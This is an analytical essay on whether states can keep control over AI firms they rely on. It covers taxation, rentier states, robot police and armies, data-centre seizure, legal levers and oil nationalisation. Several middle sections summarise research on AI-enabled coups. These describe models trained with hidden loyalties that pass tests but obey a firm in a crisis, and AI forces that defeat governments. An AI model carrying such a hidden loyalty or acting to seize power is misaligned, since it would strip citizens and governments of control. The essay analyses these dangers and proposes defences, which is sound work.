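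The main campaign group against the tax raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. Sergey Brin, a Google founder, gave $102 million, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*. Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while a Stanford study cited by CBS News estimated about $30 billion. The group therefore raised one dollar for every $90 to $300 that billionaires stood to lose. AI firms' political spending had achieved rather little earlier in the same election season. Money may have worked better here because the donors only needed voters to reject a proposal that the governor and several unions already opposed.

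According to the Stanford study, Brin, his co-founder Larry Page, the investor Peter Thiel and others had already left California, removing about $540 billion, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth, from the reach of the tax. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that technology leaders had also threatened to move their businesses. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, who supported the tax, pointed out that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared. That suggests the proposal didn't frighten investors away, although enthusiasm for AI might have brought the money in regardless.

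To limit these departures, Proposition 40 would have applied the tax to any billionaire who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, even if they moved away in February. Brin moved to Nevada shortly before that date. Proposition 42 bans backdated taxes of this kind, so California has given up one of the few ways a state can tax people who can leave.

The ease of leaving California explains much of the lost revenue and Governor Gavin Newsom's warning that the tax would cost the state money in the long run. It is less clear that it decided the vote, because the result was so close that campaign spending and the split among unions could easily have made the difference. In the same election, California voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, even though rich people can also escape that tax by moving. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9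 percent tax on household income over $1 million.

These cases suggest that taxpayers' ability to leave matters more than the state's dependence on them, but all three states face taxpayers who can move. In Norway, by contrast, oil companies can't take the oil with them. Oil and gas provide a large part of the government's revenue, yet it taxes profits from producing them at 78 percent. If dependence alone forced governments to give in to companies, Norway would presumably tax them much less. But it also saves much of the money in a huge fund, so it could manage without new oil revenue for years. Its strength may therefore come partly from the fund. Ireland could build one too if it spent less of its corporation tax revenue.

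### What oil states can and can't teach

Political scientists have long studied a similar worry about rentier states, which get most of their money from a resource like oil and little from taxing their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that greater reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces, all of which reduce the pressure on them to share power.

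In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed that relying on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. Comparing countries with each other can be misleading, since Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and in general found no such effect as a country's reliance grew.

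Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from about the late 1970s. This is a reasonable answer, because before then foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so governments had less to spend on staying in power. But Haber and Menaldo's method deals better with permanent differences between countries. The evidence that oil helps existing autocrats is also stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

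Oil money has paid for a good deal of public spending in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to list both, along with Venezuela, as countries where oil wealth has left most people in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments can look after people without giving them much say in how they are governed.

The debate is about rulers and citizens, and neither side measured rulers' power over oil companies. Ross argues that oil strengthens the ruler. The comparison therefore gives citizens of an AI-run economy a reason to worry about their government, but it is not evidence that AI firms would control that government. If anything, the timing in Andersen and Ross's reply suggests that a state can gain power over firms it depends on, since many governments already depended on oil when they took much more of the profit from oil companies, often by nationalising them.

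### Money that comes back as sales

Governments could use tax revenue to pay everyone an income once wages had disappeared. People would spend it on AI firms' products, so much of the money would return to the firms. The firms might then seem to need the state to fund their customers, which would give the state leverage.

A pessimistic view is that firms would rather do without the tax and the customers. Suppose a company makes robots. It pays tax, the government gives the money to citizens, and the citizens use it to buy some of the company's robots. The company gets its money back but loses the robots. It would do better to trade them to other firms for minerals, chips or luxuries for its owners. On this view, firms put up with mass consumption today because they also need people's work, and they would gradually stop paying for it if they no longer needed that work.

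How much the firms lose depends on whether they could have sold the goods to someone else. Suppose a food company and a chip maker each pay 15 in tax. People receive 30 and spend 25 on food and 5 on chips. Making the goods costs each company a fifth of the price.

| | Sales to people | Cost of making the goods | Tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food company | 25 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| Chip maker | 5 | 1 | 15 | −11 |
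| Both together | 30 | 6 | 30 | −6 |

If both companies had spare capacity, together they would lose 6, the cost of making the goods that people received. If they could have sold those goods to other firms at full price, they would lose all 30. The pessimistic view assumes the second case, which is more plausible in an economy where AI firms want ever more machines and energy for themselves.

Even in the first case, the state would get little leverage over firms in general, because the chip maker would want the payments to stop. The food company would want them to continue, so the government would have some allies among firms that sell to households. It could also bar people from spending their public income at a firm that had defied an order. This would put pressure on a firm whose competitors wanted its customers, but not on one that sold only to machines.

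Governments can tax firms that don't benefit from the tax, because they can threaten to seize the property of people who refuse to pay, and sometimes to imprison them. Most companies today would be better off without having to fund pensions, but they pay anyway. Their owners also need the state to protect their property. A government that owned the AI systems could fund its citizens without threatening anyone for the money.

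The pessimists answer that firms could press for small tax cuts instead of refusing to pay. A government that needed their products to run its systems might listen to them more than to people who produced nothing. If it cut an 18 percent tax by half a percentage point every year, the tax would be gone in 36 years, and no firm would have broken the law. Voters could still elect a government that promised to bring the tax back, and in a working democracy many of them would have a strong reason to. The firms would then have to judge whether that government could take their property if they didn't pay.

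## The monopoly on violence when AI does the policing and fighting

A government can tax a firm that doesn't want to pay only if somebody is willing to seize the firm's property. In a 1919 lecture, Max Weber used this power to define the state, which he described as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. Security guards can still carry guns, but only because the state lets them.

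Weber added that a ruler who wants to use force needs equipment and people who will obey. People obey partly because they accept the ruler's right to command, and partly because they would lose their pay and standing if they stopped. Weber also thought it mattered a great deal who owned the equipment. A medieval vassal brought his own horse, weapons and men to war, so the king had to bargain with him. Modern officers use weapons that belong to the state and must leave them behind if they resign.

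A robot police force would need no pay or honours. It would do whatever its software made it do, so its obedience would depend on the people who wrote the software and anyone who could change it. If an AI firm could still change the software after delivery, the firm would be in much the same position as the vassal, even if the state had paid for every robot.

### How governments get soldiers to obey

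Governments pay soldiers regularly and promise them pensions. Military law punishes mutiny, though in many armies it also requires soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders. Governments also divide command of soldiers and police. In the United States, governors normally command the National Guard, cities and counties run most of the police, and the FBI belongs to the Justice Department, so no general can command them all.

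Anyone planning to misuse security forces has to guess how many of their members will refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Plotters also have to keep their plan secret. If each of n people has a probability q of telling the authorities, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is

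(1 − q)ⁿ

With a 1 percent chance that any one person talks, the results are as follows.

| People who know about the plot | Chance that nobody talks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Real plotters choose friends they trust, so the true figures would be higher, but a plot that needs hundreds of people is still very hard to hide. A plot by five people who controlled ten thousand armed robots would fall in the first row of the table.

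Robot soldiers and police would not need to be paid, and they would obey every order unless someone had programmed them to refuse some. Command could stay divided among separate forces only if those forces ran on separate software. If one firm's model ran the army, the National Guard and the city police, a person who could secretly change that model could command all three.

### Would a government notice a private army?

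*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 blog post, is mostly about citizens. It argues that once AI can do all the work, strikes and riots will achieve nothing, because no robot army will hesitate to shoot. A commenter doubts that AI firms could together overthrow the government instead of paying their taxes.

The commenter says it isn't close to feasible in practice for American defence contractors to arm a private force and overthrow the government, although their monopoly on weapons would already allow it in theory. The commenter expects most of the obstacles to remain. Governments have the right to stop rich people from building automated armies, and a strong motive to do so. The commenter suspects that the federal government would get involved even today if Elon Musk were building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes. It would scrutinise him much more closely if the defence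 establishment thought the tanks could conquer the country. The firms would also have to seize or own all the natural resources, since otherwise the rest of the world would build the same AI later.

The commenter expects formal authority to matter more if AI systems reliably do what their designers intended. An owner has legal title to a factory, but the government has legal command of the army. If machines carry out formal orders more faithfully than people do, the government gains at least as much as the owner.

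Another commenter answers that raising a human private army means organising many people in secret, while an AI army "doesn't snitch", so one person in full control of it could seize power without worrying that the FBI would find out beforehand. The first commenter accepts that a coup is easier when it needs fewer people, but asks whether the defence establishment would really fail to see the danger or lack the means to monitor it.

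The first commenter is more convincing about tanks. Thousands of tanks need factories, steel, explosives and somewhere to drive, and governments can watch all of these without an informer. The argument is less reassuring about machines that have an innocent use. A reader quoted in economics writer Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* points out that hobbyists' radio-controlled planes gave rise to drones that now destroy oil refineries. An AI firm could own a million delivery drones and warehouse robots for ordinary business reasons. Inspectors would learn little by counting them, because the danger would be what the firm could make them do with a software update.

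The commenter who worried about silent machines also sees a group of generals or a head of government as likelier usurpers than Musk. They would take over an army that an earlier, careless government had automated. In the commenter's example, the American armed forces automate over ten years to keep up with other countries, and generals get broad control over large forces. A president who has filled the security posts with allies then loses an election, claims fraud and launches a coup, with only a few loyalists needed to carry it out. The commenter thinks this is unlikely in any particular country but is concerned that it might happen in one or two over about fifteen years.

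A coup like this would change who ruled the state and could be a disaster for citizens, but it wouldn't by itself weaken the state's power over AI firms. A president who had taken power with the state's own robots could still order a firm to switch off a system, and the directors would probably obey faster than before. The exception is a coup that needs the firm's help. If only the firm's engineers could make the robots obey the plotters, the firm could demand a great deal in return, and could make further demands whenever the new ruler needed an update.

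### Loyalty built into machines

The fullest study of this danger is *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), whose lead author is Tom Davidson, the critic of gradual disempowerment. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people today, because military force needs personnel. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Davidson and his co-authors name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup, and argue that one could happen even in an established democracy.

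Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could remove that protection. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, meaning systems that serve those leaders' interests above everything else. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could get access to abilities that nobody else has, such as a much better way to attack computer networks.

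A president can order the army to buy AI systems that are openly loyal to him. An AI firm can't give that order, so a secret loyalty suits it better. Its chief executive could have a model trained to behave well in the army's tests and in ordinary service, but to follow the firm's instructions in a crisis. The army would own the robots and issue the orders, and generals and ministers would not know they had lost control until the crisis came.

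*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), a summary of an interview with Davidson, describes three ways a small group could take power. It could subvert the existing armed forces, build its own, or, if it already held elected office, dismantle the checks on itself. A firm that built its own force would face the detection problem that the commenters argued about, but a firm that subverted the army's software would not, because the government would buy, store and guard the weapons.

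Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors test AI systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Adding suppliers makes it more likely that at least one product has a hidden loyalty, but less likely that all of them do. If each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its product, a government that buys from three suppliers instead of one raises the chance of at least one hidden loyalty from 5 to about 14 percent, but the chance that all three products have one is only 1 in 8,000.

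| | One supplier | Three suppliers, each with a third of the force |
|---|---|---|
| At least part of the force is compromised | 5% | 14% |
| Most of the force is compromised | 5% | 0.7% |
| All of the force is compromised | 5% | about 0.01% |

A government that buys its AI forces from three suppliers instead of one is more likely to have part of those forces turn against it, but much less likely to lose all of them. That is usually a good trade, because the other two thirds can fight back, and the prospect of that may deter a plotter from trying. The benefit disappears if all three suppliers build their products on the same underlying model.

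Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the study, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that measures against particular power grabs, such as these audits, could make one group's takeover less likely but another's more likely. For example, if government auditors removed every loyalty to AI firms but missed a loyalty to the president, they would make the state safer from the firms but might leave its citizens no safer.

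Hadshar also doubts that robot armies are the main danger. She expects organisations with much better AI to turn public opinion against their opponents and to offer other powerful people deals that persuade them not to interfere. If she is right, checking whether firms are building private armies would miss most of the problem, because a firm that could persuade the cabinet not to send the police against it would not need to defeat them.

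### One company far ahead

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues in Planned Obsolescence that a state could come to depend on a single AI company for its security without anyone planning it. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, they will need AI to deal with people who use AI. Software companies already need it to find and repair security holes fast enough. Auditors may need it to spot fraud, and police forces may need surveillance systems and drones of their own to stop murders by drone. Eventually every country's army would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI.

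This need not give any one company power, as long as several companies sell AI that is about equally good. Cotra notes that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But the same few months could mean far more if AI started doing most of the research that improves AI. If capability doubles every d months, a company that is g months ahead has an advantage of

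2^(g/d)

A lead of three months then gives the following advantages.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

The table shows why Cotra's argument depends so heavily on how fast capability grows. If growth is slow, a government unhappy with the leading company could buy from the next one and hardly notice the difference. If growth is fast, no other system could defend the government against the leader's, and people might be "forced to rely entirely on Claude [Anthropic's model] to protect ourselves from Claude". The table is a simplification, since capability isn't really one number and a company doubling it every week would soon run short of chips.

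The company could then sell its AI to the government. If it had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army, which would endanger even a government that had refused to depend on the company.

An obvious response is to keep several companies level with one another. Cotra thinks this is hard to arrange precisely, and a close race leaves the companies less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two other rules:

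1. A company must sell outsiders access to any model that it uses internally.
2. A company must train its models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

If a rule required AI companies to sell access to their best models, the army could use those models to look for weaknesses in its own defences. The rule would be less useful if a company ran its model on its own computers and could cut the army off, or if it sold only a little access and kept most of its chips for its own use. The rule would also put very dangerous abilities on the market. Criminals and foreign governments would want the same models, so legislators would probably have to limit who could buy access, which would bring back some of the exclusivity the rule was meant to end.

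The rule about obeying the law would do more to preserve the state's power over the company. If a court upheld an order to take a system offline and the directors ignored it, a law-abiding system would help the inspectors shut it down. It would also refuse to help a president who ignored the courts, which would give citizens some protection. Much would depend on how the system handled a disputed law, since a company with good lawyers can argue for years that an order is invalid. Legislators could prevent much of this delay by requiring the system to follow a court's order until a higher court overturned it.

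Both rules need someone outside the company to check that it complies, as Cotra says. They also have to be in force before the company's lead becomes large, because a company that could already defeat the army would obey them only if it wanted to.

### Would a state allow such a rival to exist?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks a government wouldn't let an AI company hold power independent of it. He made the argument, which Noahpinion quotes, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, Thompson argues, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. He thinks AI could give a company similar power, and that the government would then destroy it or remove its chief executive unless the company accepted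 a subordinate position.

Smith agrees, arguing that a state can no longer make laws or keep the public safe if a private militia can defeat it. This is why Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. If only one company had a superintelligent AI that obeyed it, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether he wanted the title or not. If several companies had one, the world would have a few warlords, and governments would be left over from an earlier time. Smith concludes that no state can be expected to let this happen.

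He is probably right about what governments would want. But he claims only that they would try to seize control of AI once it looked likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, and they could fail. His warlord scenario describes a world in which governments tried and failed, or tried too late.

To succeed, a government has to recognise the danger, agree to act, and send forces that the company can't disable, all before the company can resist. The first two steps are slow. If officials need four months to be sure of what they are seeing, three to get a decision and one to act, the government needs eight months in total. If a company's AI takes two years to go from worrying to unbeatable, the government has sixteen months to spare. If it takes three months, the government loses its chance to act before officials are sure of the danger.

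Governments may act late. Smith himself suspects that they haven't regulated AI agents as weapons because nobody has yet used them to do something terrible, much as few people saw airliners as weapons before September 2001. A government that reacts only after an attack may well cope with a series of growing threats, but not with a company whose first hostile act leaves nobody able to resist it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks, because the American government never had to take the bomb from a company. It ran the project that built the bomb, and the contractors worked under its orders. It would have to take frontier AI from companies that already own the computers, employ the experts and sell to much of the economy. Thompson accepts that models are not yet powerful enough to rival the military, and as long as that is true, the government can still win a fight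 with these companies for control. His argument therefore gives a government good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the government will.

Some writers on superintelligence go further and argue that it hardly matters whether a company or the government develops it first. If a defence research agency built such a system and the head of the project refused to hand it over, the president could send the army to capture the agency's data centres, but the AI would defeat the army. On this view, liberal democracy has some chance of surviving if AI improves slowly, with many people controlling it at every stage and no new generation of systems strong enough to overpower all the copies of the last one. It also has some chance if the most powerful system itself protects democracy and refuses any order that would violate people's liberties. Unless one of these conditions holds, the danger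 would remain even after the government took over a dangerous company.

### Mercenaries, slave soldiers and mutineers

Long before AI, rulers depended on armies they didn't fully control. In 1447 the Duke of Milan died without a male heir, and the citizens set up a republic. They were at war with Venice and had no strong army, so they hired Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain who had married the late duke's daughter. Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448. A month later he made a deal with them and turned his army on Milan. Venice changed sides again, but by then Sforza held many of the surrounding towns and could cut off the city's food. A hungry crowd rose against the republic's leaders, and in early 1450 Milan accepted him as duke.

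In Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought young slaves, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalry. These soldiers, called Mamluks, owed their careers to him and felt much less loyalty to his family. He died in 1249 during a French crusade against Egypt, and his Mamluks did much to defeat it. His son Turanshah then began to favour his own followers over them. A group of Mamluks killed Turanshah in May 1250, and Mamluk sultans went on to rule Egypt until 1517.

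The Russian mercenary company Wagner tried something similar in June 2023 and failed. The defence ministry had told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended the independence of their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. He occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. His men shot down several military aircraft and got to within about 200 kilometres of the capital. Few regular units fought or joined them. After about a day, Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, and the column turned back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

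Prigozhin probably said too much in public about Russia's military leaders for a plotter, but his main problem was that he was weaker than the state. He had thousands of men, while the state had hundreds of thousands of soldiers who might start fighting at any moment. He also relied on the government he was defying for money and ammunition. Vladimir Putin said a few days after the mutiny that the state had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles in a year. Sforza and the Mamluks, by contrast, were the strongest force within reach of the rulers they turned on, and could feed and equip themselves long enough to win.

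The rulers' positions also differed. Milan's republic was a year old when Sforza changed sides, and Turanshah had been in Egypt for only a few months. Putin had led Russia for more than two decades, and many officers may have expected him to survive. Three cases can't settle which of these differences mattered most. But all three rulers depended heavily on the armed group, and only two lost. Russia had relied on Wagner to take the city of Bakhmut a month before the mutiny, but it also had another army.

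An AI firm that supplied most of a country's police and military robots would resemble Sforza more than Prigozhin. It might still need the country's electricity, spare parts and data centres, which would expose it to the kind of pressure Wagner faced. In Russia, commanders could wait a day to see who was winning, and their hesitation protected both sides. Robots would act at once, as someone had configured them to, and a mutiny might be over before anyone could broker a deal.

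The Mamluks' example is also relevant to writing loyalty into software. Al-Salih's training produced excellent soldiers, but his son couldn't inherit their loyalty. Similarly, if a system is loyal to a particular president, it's unclear what it would do when he dies or loses an election. Making the system loyal to the office avoids this problem.

Sforza and the Mamluks became the rulers of their states, collecting taxes and commanding the other soldiers, rather than remaining private suppliers that the state couldn't control. If the owners of an AI firm did the same, they would be the government, and the firm would no longer be a private company that the state had failed to govern.

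### Seizing the data centres

A government that still has a loyal force can send it to the firm's data centres. These are easy to find because they are large and don't move, and the biggest use as much electricity as a city. Officers can cut the power at the substation. Backup generators can usually keep the computers running for a day or two before needing more fuel.

Switching a data centre off is much easier than taking it over. To run it, the state would need engineers, passwords and a usable copy of the model. If the firm had encrypted the model, it might be able to destroy the key from another country within seconds of the first officer's arrival, leaving the state with the chips but no usable model. The state could avoid this problem if it already held its own copy.

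An invented example shows how closing a firm's data centre for six months would hurt the firm and the state. Normally, the firm earns $8 billion a month from the data centre after tax, and the treasury collects $2 billion a month. Until someone else can do the work, the closure does $30 billion of damage a month to public services and the wider economy, all counted here as the state's loss.

| Situation | Firm's loss | State's loss |
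|---|---|---|
| Rival firms take over the work and the tax after a month | $48 billion | $32 billion |
| The state runs the data centre itself after a month and keeps the income | $48 billion | a gain of $8 billion |
| Nobody can take over the work | $48 billion | $192 billion |
| Nobody can take over the work, and the firm keeps three quarters of its profit by running the model abroad | $12 billion | $192 billion |

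The state loses less than the firm when someone else can soon do the work, and four times as much as the firm when nobody can. In the last case the state loses sixteen times as much, and the firm might bear the closure quite easily.

The side with the smaller loss doesn't always win. A large state might be able to borrow $192 billion, and directors who face prison might give in on the first morning. A government might also accept a heavy loss in one dispute so that other firms believe its next threat. But it can't do that if closing the data centre also stops payments to the police or leaves the army unable to fight.

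The officers also need equipment that doesn't depend on the firm they are raiding. If the police plan the raid with the firm's AI, the firm may learn about it before the officers leave the station. If their drones, radios and vehicles run on the firm's data centre, they will stop working when the officers cut its power. A government could guard against this quite cheaply, with a few hundred trained officers for each large site rather than a human army. They would need vehicles and radios that work without AI, paper maps, and engineers who know which cables to cut.

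Such a unit could beat a firm that relied on lawyers and the threat of economic damage. It would be little use against a firm that had already copied its systems to several countries or had armed robots guarding its sites. A government that wanted to keep seizure as a last resort would therefore have to inspect sites and limit armed guards, human or robot, while it could still take those sites by force.

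## The state's control of property rights

A government can hurt a firm that owns a data centre without raiding it. The firm's property is a set of claims to buildings, chips, models and money, and most of them would be worth far less if courts stopped recognising them and police stopped enforcing the courts' rulings. Crooked Timber's *Render unto Caesar* (2014) traces this view of property to the Gospels. When the Pharisees asked whether Jews should pay Roman taxes, Jesus pointed to the emperor's head on a coin and told them to give Caesar what was Caesar's. The post extends the point to rent from land whose title a state issued, and to dividends from a company set up under state law. The owners' rights first came from a state, usually on condition that they paid tax.

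The post is a reply to Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who thought property rights strictly limit what any state may take. That dispute is about what a state is entitled to do, but a state's power depends on what a firm could keep if the state stopped helping it.

An AI firm would need the state's help much more to hold some kinds of property than others. If a crowd occupied its data centre and the police refused to come, the firm would need its own guards. It relies less on the law to protect its model weights, which it guards mainly with encryption and secrecy. It can also collect many of its bills without a court by cutting off customers who don't pay. But the money arrives in a bank account, which a court can freeze the same day, and the firm would then struggle to pay for electricity.

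### Owners need the police too

Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that people whose work nobody needs would have only kindness to rely on. One reply is that owners already rely on it. A shareholder's claim to a factory rests on a piece of paper and an expectation that the police will take her side, and the police have no deeper reason to obey her than people once had to obey a king. If the state disappeared, somebody stronger would take the factory. On this view, AI need not favour owners over the government.

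The counterargument is that legal titles last only while they roughly match what people need from each other. Kings and feudal lords also had legal titles, and most lost their power once industry and firearms had made the old arrangement obsolete. An owner whose robots guard her factory and obey nobody else might not care whether the police honour her legal title.

An owner with robots would still have to worry about other owners with robots. A hundred such owners could each pay to defend their property against the other ninety-nine, or they could share a court and a police force. Sharing would be much cheaper, so most owners would probably want some state to exist, though not necessarily one that could give them orders.

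Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, argues that the richest technology owners talk about deregulation but depend on a strong and wealthy state to enrich themselves, so they are trying to reorganise its institutions in their favour. She also thinks ordinary economic regulation does little to limit their power. If she is right, the owners' need for the state gives ministers leverage over them only as long as the owners don't choose the ministers.

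### The levers

A state that enforces property claims can also attach conditions to them, limit them or take them over. The main ways to do this to an AI firm are as follows.

| Lever | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for land and power | Officials refuse planning permission or a grid connection, or attach conditions | It does little to sites that are already running |
| Antitrust | A court splits the firm or makes it share technology with rivals, which gives the state other suppliers | It takes years |
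| Export licences | The firm needs permission to send chips or models abroad | It directly affects only foreign business |
| Company charters | The state withdraws limited liability, or the company's legal existence, if the firm breaks its conditions | The firm can register elsewhere |
| Compulsory orders | The firm must fill the government's orders before those of other customers | Somebody at the firm still has to do the work |
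| Nationalisation | The state becomes the owner and appoints the managers | The state needs people or systems that can run the firm |
| Public shareholding | The state votes on decisions, or vetoes them, as a part-owner | Other owners can outvote a small stake |

Antitrust is probably too slow to help a government in a dispute with an AI firm. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled that the monopoly was illegal in August 2024. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Such a case would be more useful if the government brought it years before it expected a dispute, so that it had several suppliers by the time one arose.

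Limited liability is an old privilege that owners tend to take for granted. If an AI firm with $2 billion in assets does $10 billion of damage, its victims can take the $2 billion but can't pursue the shareholders for the rest. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that the state should not extend this privilege to catastrophic risks that nobody could pay for afterwards. It calls for Congress to set up licensing, independent testing and a power to halt dangerous work before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and can't cancel about 80 percent of it, or $414 billion. A firm with commitments that large would fight very hard against a six-month shutdown.

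Each of these measures also depends on someone to carry it out. A bank has to freeze the firm's account, and a grid operator has to cut off its power. If the firm's own AI systems do those jobs, the state's order may not be carried out, for the same reason that a state can't rely on automated police whose software the firm controls.

### What the American government has tried

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them after 18 days, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has since said that the government would probably impose such controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific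 statute or set of published rules limits this power.

Washington's formal authority over new models was much weaker. An executive order that same month set up a voluntary review and gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was describing what was in effect a licensing system, under a framework that the government had not published. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would create a formal power to shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Officials seem to have had some power without the matching formal authority, because they could threaten firms with a law written for another purpose.

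The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct companies to supply the military or meet an emergency. The Biden administration used it in 2024 to make AI developers report their safety tests, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

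In November 2026 Pentagon leaders reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to get Jensen Huang back as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after he had left over a scandal. The Act doesn't let a president appoint anyone to run a company. But Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* explains that officials could have forced Nvidia to make more for the military, which would have cut its profits. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Donald Trump phoned into one of its meetings. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* says that the board reportedly didn't feel threatened and that an unnamed Pentagon official denied the discussions took place. If the report is accurate, it shows how far the government might go to control a firm it relies on, in this case to bring back an executive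 whom officials thought the country couldn't do without.

The American government has also become a shareholder. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, including about 10 percent of Intel and 2 percent of GlobalFoundries, which both make chips, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress hadn't approved the programme. No stake in a leading AI developer had followed, but several people had proposed one:

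- In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea that each leading AI company should give the public 5 percent of its shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.
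- In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation, on the ground that oligarchs shouldn't hold a weapon of mass destruction (Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*).
- In late November Trump said of a stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking, or about 1.3 percent of one year's federal revenue. The stake would give the government very little control. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares and didn't get a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, by contrast, lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A government that wanted the power to switch off an AI system would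 do better with a single share that carried a veto than with a dividend-paying stake of 5 percent.

### How oil states took over the oil

In 1970 foreign companies produced most of the oil in the Middle East and Venezuela, and their payments funded the governments there. By 1980 the governments owned nearly all of it. Algeria took 51 percent of the French companies' operations in February 1971, and Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company in June 1972. Kuwait took 60 percent of its main producer in 1974 and the rest in 1975. Venezuela took over its whole industry on 1 January 1976. Saudi Arabia bought 25 percent of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and owned the whole company by 1980.

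Kuwait and Saudi Arabia are among the strongest examples of a state controlling the firms it lives off. Few governments have depended as heavily on a handful of companies as these two did. The companies had already drilled their wells, which weakened their bargaining position in the way Raymond Vernon described.

Iran had tried the same thing in 1951 and failed. Its government nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which withdrew its British staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Iranian output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952, while the other big companies pumped more in neighbouring countries. In August 1953 British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. A group of foreign companies was running the industry again by the end of 1954.

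In 1951 Iran had as much legal right to its oil as Venezuela did in 1976, but it had few senior engineers, no tankers and almost no willing buyers. By the 1970s demand for oil was much stronger and independent buyers were common. Many producers also took control of their oil within a few years of each other, so the oil companies couldn't replace what they lost by pumping more in neighboring countries.

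The later governments also made sure to keep the people who knew how to run the oil industry. Most of the staff in Venezuela's oilfields were already Venezuelan. The new national company turned the foreign subsidiaries into state-owned ones with much the same employees, and paid the former owners for technical help. Saudi Arabia paid Aramco's former shareholders a fee of about 21 cents a barrel for their services. It also kept the company's American managers, and Aramco didn't have a Saudi president until 1984.

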